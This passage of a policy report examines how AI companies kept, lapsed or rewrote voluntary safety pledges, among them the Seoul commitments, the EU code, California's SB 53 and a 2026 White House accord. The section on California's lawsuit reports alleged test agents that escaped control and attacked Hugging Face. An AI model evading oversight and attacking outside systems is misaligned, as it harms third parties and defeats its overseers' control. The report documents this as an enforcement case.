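The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

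METR's index makes the signatories look better because METR counts published documents without grading them. It listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories in March 2025 and from the same twelve in December 2025.

| Status in March and December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
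| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Ten of the twelve frameworks came from the original sixteen companies, so the Midas Project apparently judged about four of them incomplete. It named Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short. xAI still had only a draft in March but had replaced it with a final version by December. NVIDIA's framework seems to have come later than most, since an earlier version of METR's index did not include it.

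The summit deadline probably helped get companies to announce frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the twelve or so existing frameworks in 2025. At least seven therefore appeared in the six weeks before the summit or after it.

Most companies that missed the deadline have not caught up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight signatories without a framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese ones. The most recent evidence, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only seven of the signatories and uses information up to 3 June 2026. Mistral AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) still had no published framework by then, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The record of the other companies in the bottom row is less certain after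 December 2025.

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. Several of the companies that didn't publish one have particular explanations. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline, and Inflection AI had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft. Mistral AI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers of the riskiest models to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may have shown regulators an unpublished framework, but at Seoul it promised to publish one.

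Publishing a framework fulfils the Seoul promises only if the framework contains what the company promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) recorded the contents of all twelve published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that measure, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had fulfilled the core of the pledge.

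*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

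### How well did companies keep an earlier pledge?

Sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and ten of them also signed at Seoul. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how far the sixteen had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers scored every company on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

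Companies met an average of 53 percent of the items, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, with an average of 17 percent and zeros for eleven of the sixteen companies. (A passage in the results gives 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

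The best result, 92 percent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce either and passed automatically.

Companies that signed in the first round scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed two months later scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If they are right, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway, so a high score is weak evidence that the pledge changed a company's conduct.

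The scores can also be wrong about any one company. A zero means the researchers found no public document, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. A company can also get credit for a policy that it publishes but ignores. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

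Outsiders face the same difficulty with the Seoul commitments, which also let companies keep sensitive details from the public. Anyone can see that a framework is missing or that a report came late, but it is much harder to find out whether a company ran the tests it describes, or how close a model came to a threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice, but it relies on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. Independent testers could check some of this, but none of the twelve frameworks includes a promise to let them publish their findings without interference.

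### Google releases a model before its safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models available, without publishing any safety test results. According to a timeline in PauseAI's campaign document *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the release was "experimental". On 16 April Google published a six-page model card, a document that describes how a company built and tested a model. The card did not mention outside testers until Google added a reference to them twelve days later, without naming them.

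A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the episode "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was honouring the Seoul commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers of its models, including Gemini 2.5.

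The complaint about timing is weaker than the complaint about testers. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deployment, but the text sets no date for reporting the results, and even PauseAI writes only that the delay violated the "spirit" of that paragraph. Signatories also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, yet in April Google had not answered a journalist's direct questions about the UK institute. It answered in August, five months after the release.

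A company can also argue that the promise doesn't cover a particular model. Nolan reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments also let each company decide which of its models count as frontier models.

By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models it uses only internally. It had also weakened its pledge to pause development.

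### California makes the frameworks binding

Some signatories are now legally required to follow their published frameworks. A California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice also call for frameworks.

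The first public dispute under SB 53 came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model in that class, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

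OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and had relied on indirect ones. A lawyer at the campaign group Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

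OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model. If a company interprets its own rules at the moment it needs to satisfy them, outsiders can hardly show that it broke them unless a court is willing to read the rules differently.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. No court has yet tested the allegations, but the case shows how a state can use a company's safety assurances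 as evidence against it even without a law about safety frameworks.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic acted more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework any developer published, had committed it to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards alone. It also argued that a company that paused by itself would fall behind less careful rivals. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

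Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now promises to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that they first reacted rather negatively but came to see the change more favourably, because an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that a footnote to the old pause commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Many readers had thought the commitment was firmer than it was, and some lost trust in Anthropic when the company dropped it.

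Whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments is hard to settle. Signatories promised to stop if they could not make a model safe enough, but they may change their "approaches" if they publicly explain why. Anthropic explained its changes at length. The clause plainly covers a new method of setting thresholds. Reading it as permission to drop the promise to stop is a stretch, but nobody is responsible for ruling on it.

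By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some cited what competitors might do. This resembles an exit cascade, although none of the companies has left the commitments. A developer that believes its rivals will no longer pause has more to lose by pausing, because they would overtake it. Williams and Freund had warned that other companies might follow Anthropic's example, but the order of events isn't enough to establish whether they did.

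Companies now change their frameworks so often that outsiders struggle to keep up. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four more versions of its framework between February and November 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show most of its changes. When a developer doesn't do this, readers can't easily tell whether a new version is stronger or weaker than the last.

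### Why lapse instead of leaving?

Suppose that a company's place on the list is worth $100,000 a year, but the cost of keeping its promises has risen to $400,000. These figures are invented. The company can keep its promises, let them lapse quietly, rewrite them in public or announce that it is leaving.

If the company leaves, journalists are certain to notice, and the bad publicity costs it $500,000. A lapse would cost $1 million if outsiders proved it, but the chance of that is only 20 percent. Rewriting the promise draws criticism that costs $150,000, but it halves the cost of keeping the promise. Now suppose a law makes the company's framework binding. The chance of being caught in a lapse rises to 60 percent and the cost to $2 million, including fines and legal fees. Leaving the list no longer saves the $400,000, because the law still applies.

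| Option | Result without the law | Result with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 100 − 400 = −300 | 100 − 400 = −300 |
| Let it lapse | 100 − 20% of 1,000 = −100 | 100 − 60% of 2,000 = −1,100 |
| Rewrite it | 100 − 150 − 200 = −250 | 100 − 150 − 200 = −250 |
| Announce an exit | −500 | −500 − 400 = −900 |

(Results are in thousands of dollars a year.)

The company lets its promises lapse if the law is not in place and rewrites them if it is. It never benefits from leaving, which is consistent with the fact that no company has left the list of signatories.

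A lapse harms a company less than an exit, mainly because the company can deny the lapse. Google could describe a three-week delay as part of an experimental release, and OpenAI could say that critics had misread its framework. A resignation is harder to deny because it has a date and a text, and the first company to resign from the Seoul commitments would get all the attention. The American banks that quit the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had faced government threats over their membership, but no AI developer is known to have faced one, so a company that left would gain little approval to offset the criticism.

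Staying on the list could become risky for a company that has stopped following the commitments. A court might treat its signature as a continuing claim that it follows them, and the company would then be safer off the list.

### Can other people enforce the promise?

A public promise gives outsiders something specific to hold a company to, even if the sponsor does nothing. PauseAI could cite numbered paragraphs of the commitments in its case against Google, and lawmakers could repeat the charge. Google then named a government tester that it had declined to discuss. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's release with the company's own framework. Without a written promise, these critics could have argued only that the companies should have done better.

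Promises can also influence decisions inside a company. Anthropic says its policy required certain safeguards for launching new models, and that it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply. This is its own account, but the mechanism is plausible, because an employee who wants to delay a launch has a stronger argument if the company has publicly said it will not launch without a particular test.

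Legislators may have made the most use of the frameworks. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. If the Seoul deadline led some companies to write frameworks they would not otherwise have written, the pledge gave legislators more existing practice to build on. But the leading developers already had frameworks before the summit, so the laws might have followed anyway.

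This kind of enforcement depends on somebody paying attention. Journalists and campaigners watch Google and OpenAI closely. The Technology Innovation Institute and 01.AI have attracted far less criticism, even though they published no safety framework.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer decide most of what goes in it, so a strict framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as little more than adopting a plan of one's choice and being honest about it. Anthropic now has a separate compliance document for its legal obligations, and it says the safety goals on its new public list are not "hard commitments". It says it will grade its own progress towards them.

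## Why do AI companies sign one pledge and refuse another?

Companies that sign a pledge differ from those that don't in so many ways that comparing the two groups rarely shows why the signers signed. Comparing one company's choices across several pledges can be more useful. Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but refused the EU's code of practice for AI models in July 2025. The company had changed little in between, so the reason is more likely to be a difference in what the pledges ask for, who sponsors them, or what legal effect signing has.

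This method has weaknesses too. A company's politics and products can change between pledges, and most pledges differ in text, sponsor and legal effect all at once. The clearest evidence comes from the few cases in which only one of these changed.

### Five pledges and eleven developers

The two White House pledges in the table are national and appear only for comparison. A dash means no list or report names the company, perhaps because nobody asked it to join.

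| Developer | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024–25) | EU code (2025) | White House accord (September 2026) | Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Contributed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
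| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | – |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Contributed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Signed | – | Signed | Contributed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| xAI | – | Signed | Signed one chapter of three | Signed | – |
| Mistral AI | – | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | – |

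The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven companies to sign in 2023, and Nvidia joined in a second round two months later. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the EU code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four of the pledges that clearly collected signatures, so their choices reveal little about what companies look for in a pledge. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are more informative because each signed some pledges and not others.

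Of the eight American developers, five signed the whole EU code, and three of those five also signed the White House accord. The three that did not sign the whole code (Meta, Nvidia and xAI) all signed the accord. Eight companies are too few to show that one pledge served as a substitute for the other. But the pattern suggests that a company's general willingness to make promises about AI does not fully explain which pledges it signs.

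### What does signing the EU code offer?

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Act states their duties in broad terms. The code of practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, turns those duties into specific steps. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models.

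A provider has to obey the law whether or not it signs the code. It can show compliance by following the code or by another suitable method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The disinformation code that Twitter left in 2023 was similarly linked to a law.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers signatories "increased trust" from the Commission and others. Companies that don't sign don't get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. They might also face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, says signatories can expect smaller fines. All of this belongs in G, better treatment by officials, in the participation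 condition.

Two companies facing the same law and regulator can sensibly make opposite choices about signing the code. Suppose a provider has worldwide sales of €100 billion. (All the figures here are invented except the Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of sales.) The maximum fine would be €3 billion. If signing lowers the yearly chance of such a fine from 2 percent to 1 percent, signing is worth €30 million a year. It also saves the €10 million the company would otherwise spend on building its own proof of compliance, for a total benefit of €40 million. The company signs if the code's extra measures cost it €15 million, but refuses if they cost €80 million, perhaps because it would have to change how it gathers training data.

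About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission now lists 21 companies plus xAI. Accexible was on an earlier version of the Commission's list but is missing from the current one. Small firms may have closed, or decided that the rules for model providers did not apply to them. All the large companies that signed in 2025 are still listed.

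The code has no deadline for signing, so an unsure company can wait to see how regulators treat the first signatories. It could not easily have done this with the Seoul commitments.

### Why did Meta refuse the code and xAI sign part of it?

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the company refused because the code created legal uncertainties for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

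Companies rarely refuse in public like this, and none is known to have done so for the Seoul commitments. Meta may have judged that journalists would notice its absence anyway, since the Commission was about to publish the signatories' names. Meta also had a sympathetic audience at home. Bertuzzi reports that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

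Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty and the Commission's promise of certainty could both be right. A signatory knows that regulators accept the code as a way to comply, but not how strictly they will interpret each measure. Signing also gives regulators a more detailed text to hold the company to.

xAI split its answer. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter but not the other two, because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It now has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on those subjects.

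xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter but not the rest of the code is the cleanest comparison available. The company, the sponsor, the law and the date were all the same, so the content of the chapters must have made the difference. The decision also suggests that a sponsor can gain a partial member by letting companies sign chapters separately, since xAI might have refused the safety chapter too if the code had been all or nothing.

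Meta could have signed the EU's safety chapter alone but did not, so copyright can't have been its only objection. It had already promised a safety framework at Seoul and published one. It may have thought the EU chapter required much more, or it may not have wanted an EU office to judge its safety work against a text it had signed.

Microsoft's first reaction was much warmer. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the company would probably sign once it had read the documents, and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and AI services to European businesses, many of which want suppliers whose legal position is clear. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and few advertisers would ask whether it had signed. Access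 to buyers (M) may therefore have been worth more to Microsoft and Amazon than to Meta, although neither Microsoft nor Amazon has given this as its reason.

### Enforcement begins

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The value of signing now depends on how regulators use these powers.

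The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

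TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology site, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. It reports that the questions on copyright and transparency went especially to providers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office. That would be an early sign that cooperation leads to gentler treatment, but the site is a weak source, and joining the talks is not the same as signing the code.

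Signing the code has not spared companies from questions after an incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both had signed the whole code. Any advantage from signing may appear only later, when the Commission decides whether to open a case and how large a fine to impose.

The Commission could take years to fine a company. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules of October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The longer a company remains exposed to a fine, the more valuable any protection from signing becomes. Whether signing does protect companies can be judged only by comparing how the Commission punishes signatories and non-signatories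 for similar breaches.

### A White House accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, fourteen months after Meta refused the EU code, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an AI safety pledge at the White House. Its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the White House also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed too. (Later reports list Musk's company as SpaceX.)

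Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed;
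3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord's third layer goes further than the Seoul text, under which companies need only explain how outsiders help to judge risks. But the four layers include no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to withhold a dangerous model, and the accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

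Zuckerberg helped shape the accord as well as signing it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation he had the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds detail from Gold's report and a later one in Politico. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed the accord. Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, and two of them said Huang and government officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

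A company that drafts a pledge can choose promises that are easy for it to keep. Zuckerberg still included an outside audit, which Meta would have to pay for and which could reveal problems. The burden will depend on how independent the auditor is and who can read the results.

The original text set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines that the six companies had accepted (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

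Potoski and Prakash warned that companies may hesitate to join if a sponsor can tighten the rules later. The sponsor of this accord tightened them within ten weeks, and all six companies agreed. The new terms were mild, though, and nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. When the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that oversees the accord, started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

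### Why did Microsoft and Amazon not sign?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Neither appears to have publicly explained why.

Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so a general dislike of pledges can't be the reason. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* also lists both among the companies that promised in 2024 to fight deceptive AI content in elections.

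Reluctance to deal with the Trump administration is also an unlikely explanation. In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft joined a pledge that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). In August Microsoft and other companies reviewed a federal framework for evaluating AI models (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The administration was the sponsor in both March and September, so something else must have changed.

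The remaining explanations are guesses. Zuckerberg's draft existed for about a week at most before the lunch, which may have been too little time for the lawyers at two large companies, although Google's managed it. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021 and may not have come to sign on its behalf. Both companies also earn much of their AI income by selling access to other developers' models, so they may have thought the accord was meant for those developers, but Nvidia signed it even though it mainly sells chips. They may also have disliked endorsing a competitor's text.

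Whatever the reason, their absence shows that a pledge with no penalties doesn't automatically attract every company that has accepted stricter ones.

### Did companies sign the Dumfries House Principles?

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The principles include making AI safe, honest and transparent by design and keeping humans in control of it.

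Reports disagree about what part companies played in the AI principles from King Charles's summit. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, and says it is unclear how binding the principles are. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports the foundation's account that it held confidential talks with participants and that people from those five companies and Amazon were among those who "worked on" the principles. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), says company representatives were "on hand" at the publication and doesn't mention signatures.

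The table above lists the companies as contributors because the foundation organised the process and its account deserves the most weight. The foundation meant the principles as values against which companies and governments could judge their own choices, and said they were not a system of regulation.

Companies that only contributed to the principles are harder to hold to the text than signatories would be, because they can say that they only took part in a discussion. Contributing still brings some of the reputation benefit (R), including a reception at Buckingham Palace, with almost no legal or political risk (E). Unless the foundation publishes a list of companies that have adopted the principles, the principles are not a voluntary regime in the sense used here, and no company can lapse from them or leave.

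### Three explanations for Meta's choices

Meta refused to sign a code tied to an EU law, then drafted an accord without penalties. It may have wanted to head off regulation, objected to what the EU code required, or wanted to please its own government. The other companies' choices help test these explanations.

| Explanation | Meta | xAI | Microsoft and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading off a law | Fits both choices | Fits the accord | Does not fit |
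| Objecting to the text | Fits both choices | Fits both choices | No known objection |
| Pleasing the home government | Fits both choices | Fits the accord but not the EU chapter it signed | Does not fit |

A company that joins voluntary regimes to forestall laws would refuse the European pledge and sign the American one. The AI Act had already passed by July 2025, so signing the European code could not prevent it. The United States had no comparable federal law in September 2026, but one was becoming more likely. Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that AI executives were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, and LaCasse now describes the next Congress as Democrat-led. The accord's origin in a talk with the Speaker, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote, also fits this motive.

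Companies can sign the same text for different reasons, and at least Anthropic doesn't seem to have signed the accord to avoid all regulation. According to Mascellino, the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the other signatories, have since published their own views on how governments should regulate AI.

**Objecting to the text.** The accord fits on one page and has no copyright chapter, so Kaplan's complaint about excessive measures would not apply to it. xAI's choices show that an AI developer can care a great deal about such details. Meta's two decisions don't show whether it disliked this particular code or any legally enforceable one.

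Meta's response to a US bill that made the accord's four layers compulsory would help show which of the two motives was behind its objection in Europe. If Meta supported the bill, it probably objected to the text. If it lobbied against a law requiring what Zuckerberg himself had proposed, it was more likely trying to avoid regulation.

Washington's approval was evidently not decisive for most of the eight American developers, though it may have mattered more to Meta. Five of the eight signed the whole code while officials in Washington were criticising it, and two of those five then stayed out of the president's own accord, although it gave him a public success. Meta refused the code, which did it no harm in Washington.

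These cases are good evidence that a pledge's text affects whether companies sign, and weaker evidence about the effect of its legal consequences. Meta signed every pledge in the table that collected signatures and had no direct legal effect, and refused the only one tied to a law. But Meta refused only once, and the code it refused also had the most detailed text. The link to a law may have attracted Microsoft and Amazon, since it gave them something in return for their promises.

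### A first step or a substitute for law?

Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies would do more later and called the text "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Georg Kell defended the UN Global Compact's low entry barrier similarly. The December deadlines give the argument some support. Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict. Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, but noted that the accord leaves other questions open.

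Critics think the accord takes the place of stronger measures. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. On this view, the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions, and a company under competitive pressure will not keep a promise that slows it down unless a court can force it to. Several developers have weakened their pledges to pause, as described earlier, which supports that concern.

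The two sides disagree partly about what would happen without the accord. If Congress would have passed nothing, outside audits are a gain even if some companies do them badly. If legislators see the accord as a reason to wait, the public could get promises with no penalty instead of a stricter law. In the experiments described earlier, voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when every company in an industry had joined. So if Zuckerberg achieved his aim of an accord for the whole industry, it would be more likely to displace a stricter law, as critics fear.

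So far the accord has not ended the pressure for rules. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the chair of the task force. LaCasse reports that they called for strong security standards for autonomous AI agents and faster work on defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks.
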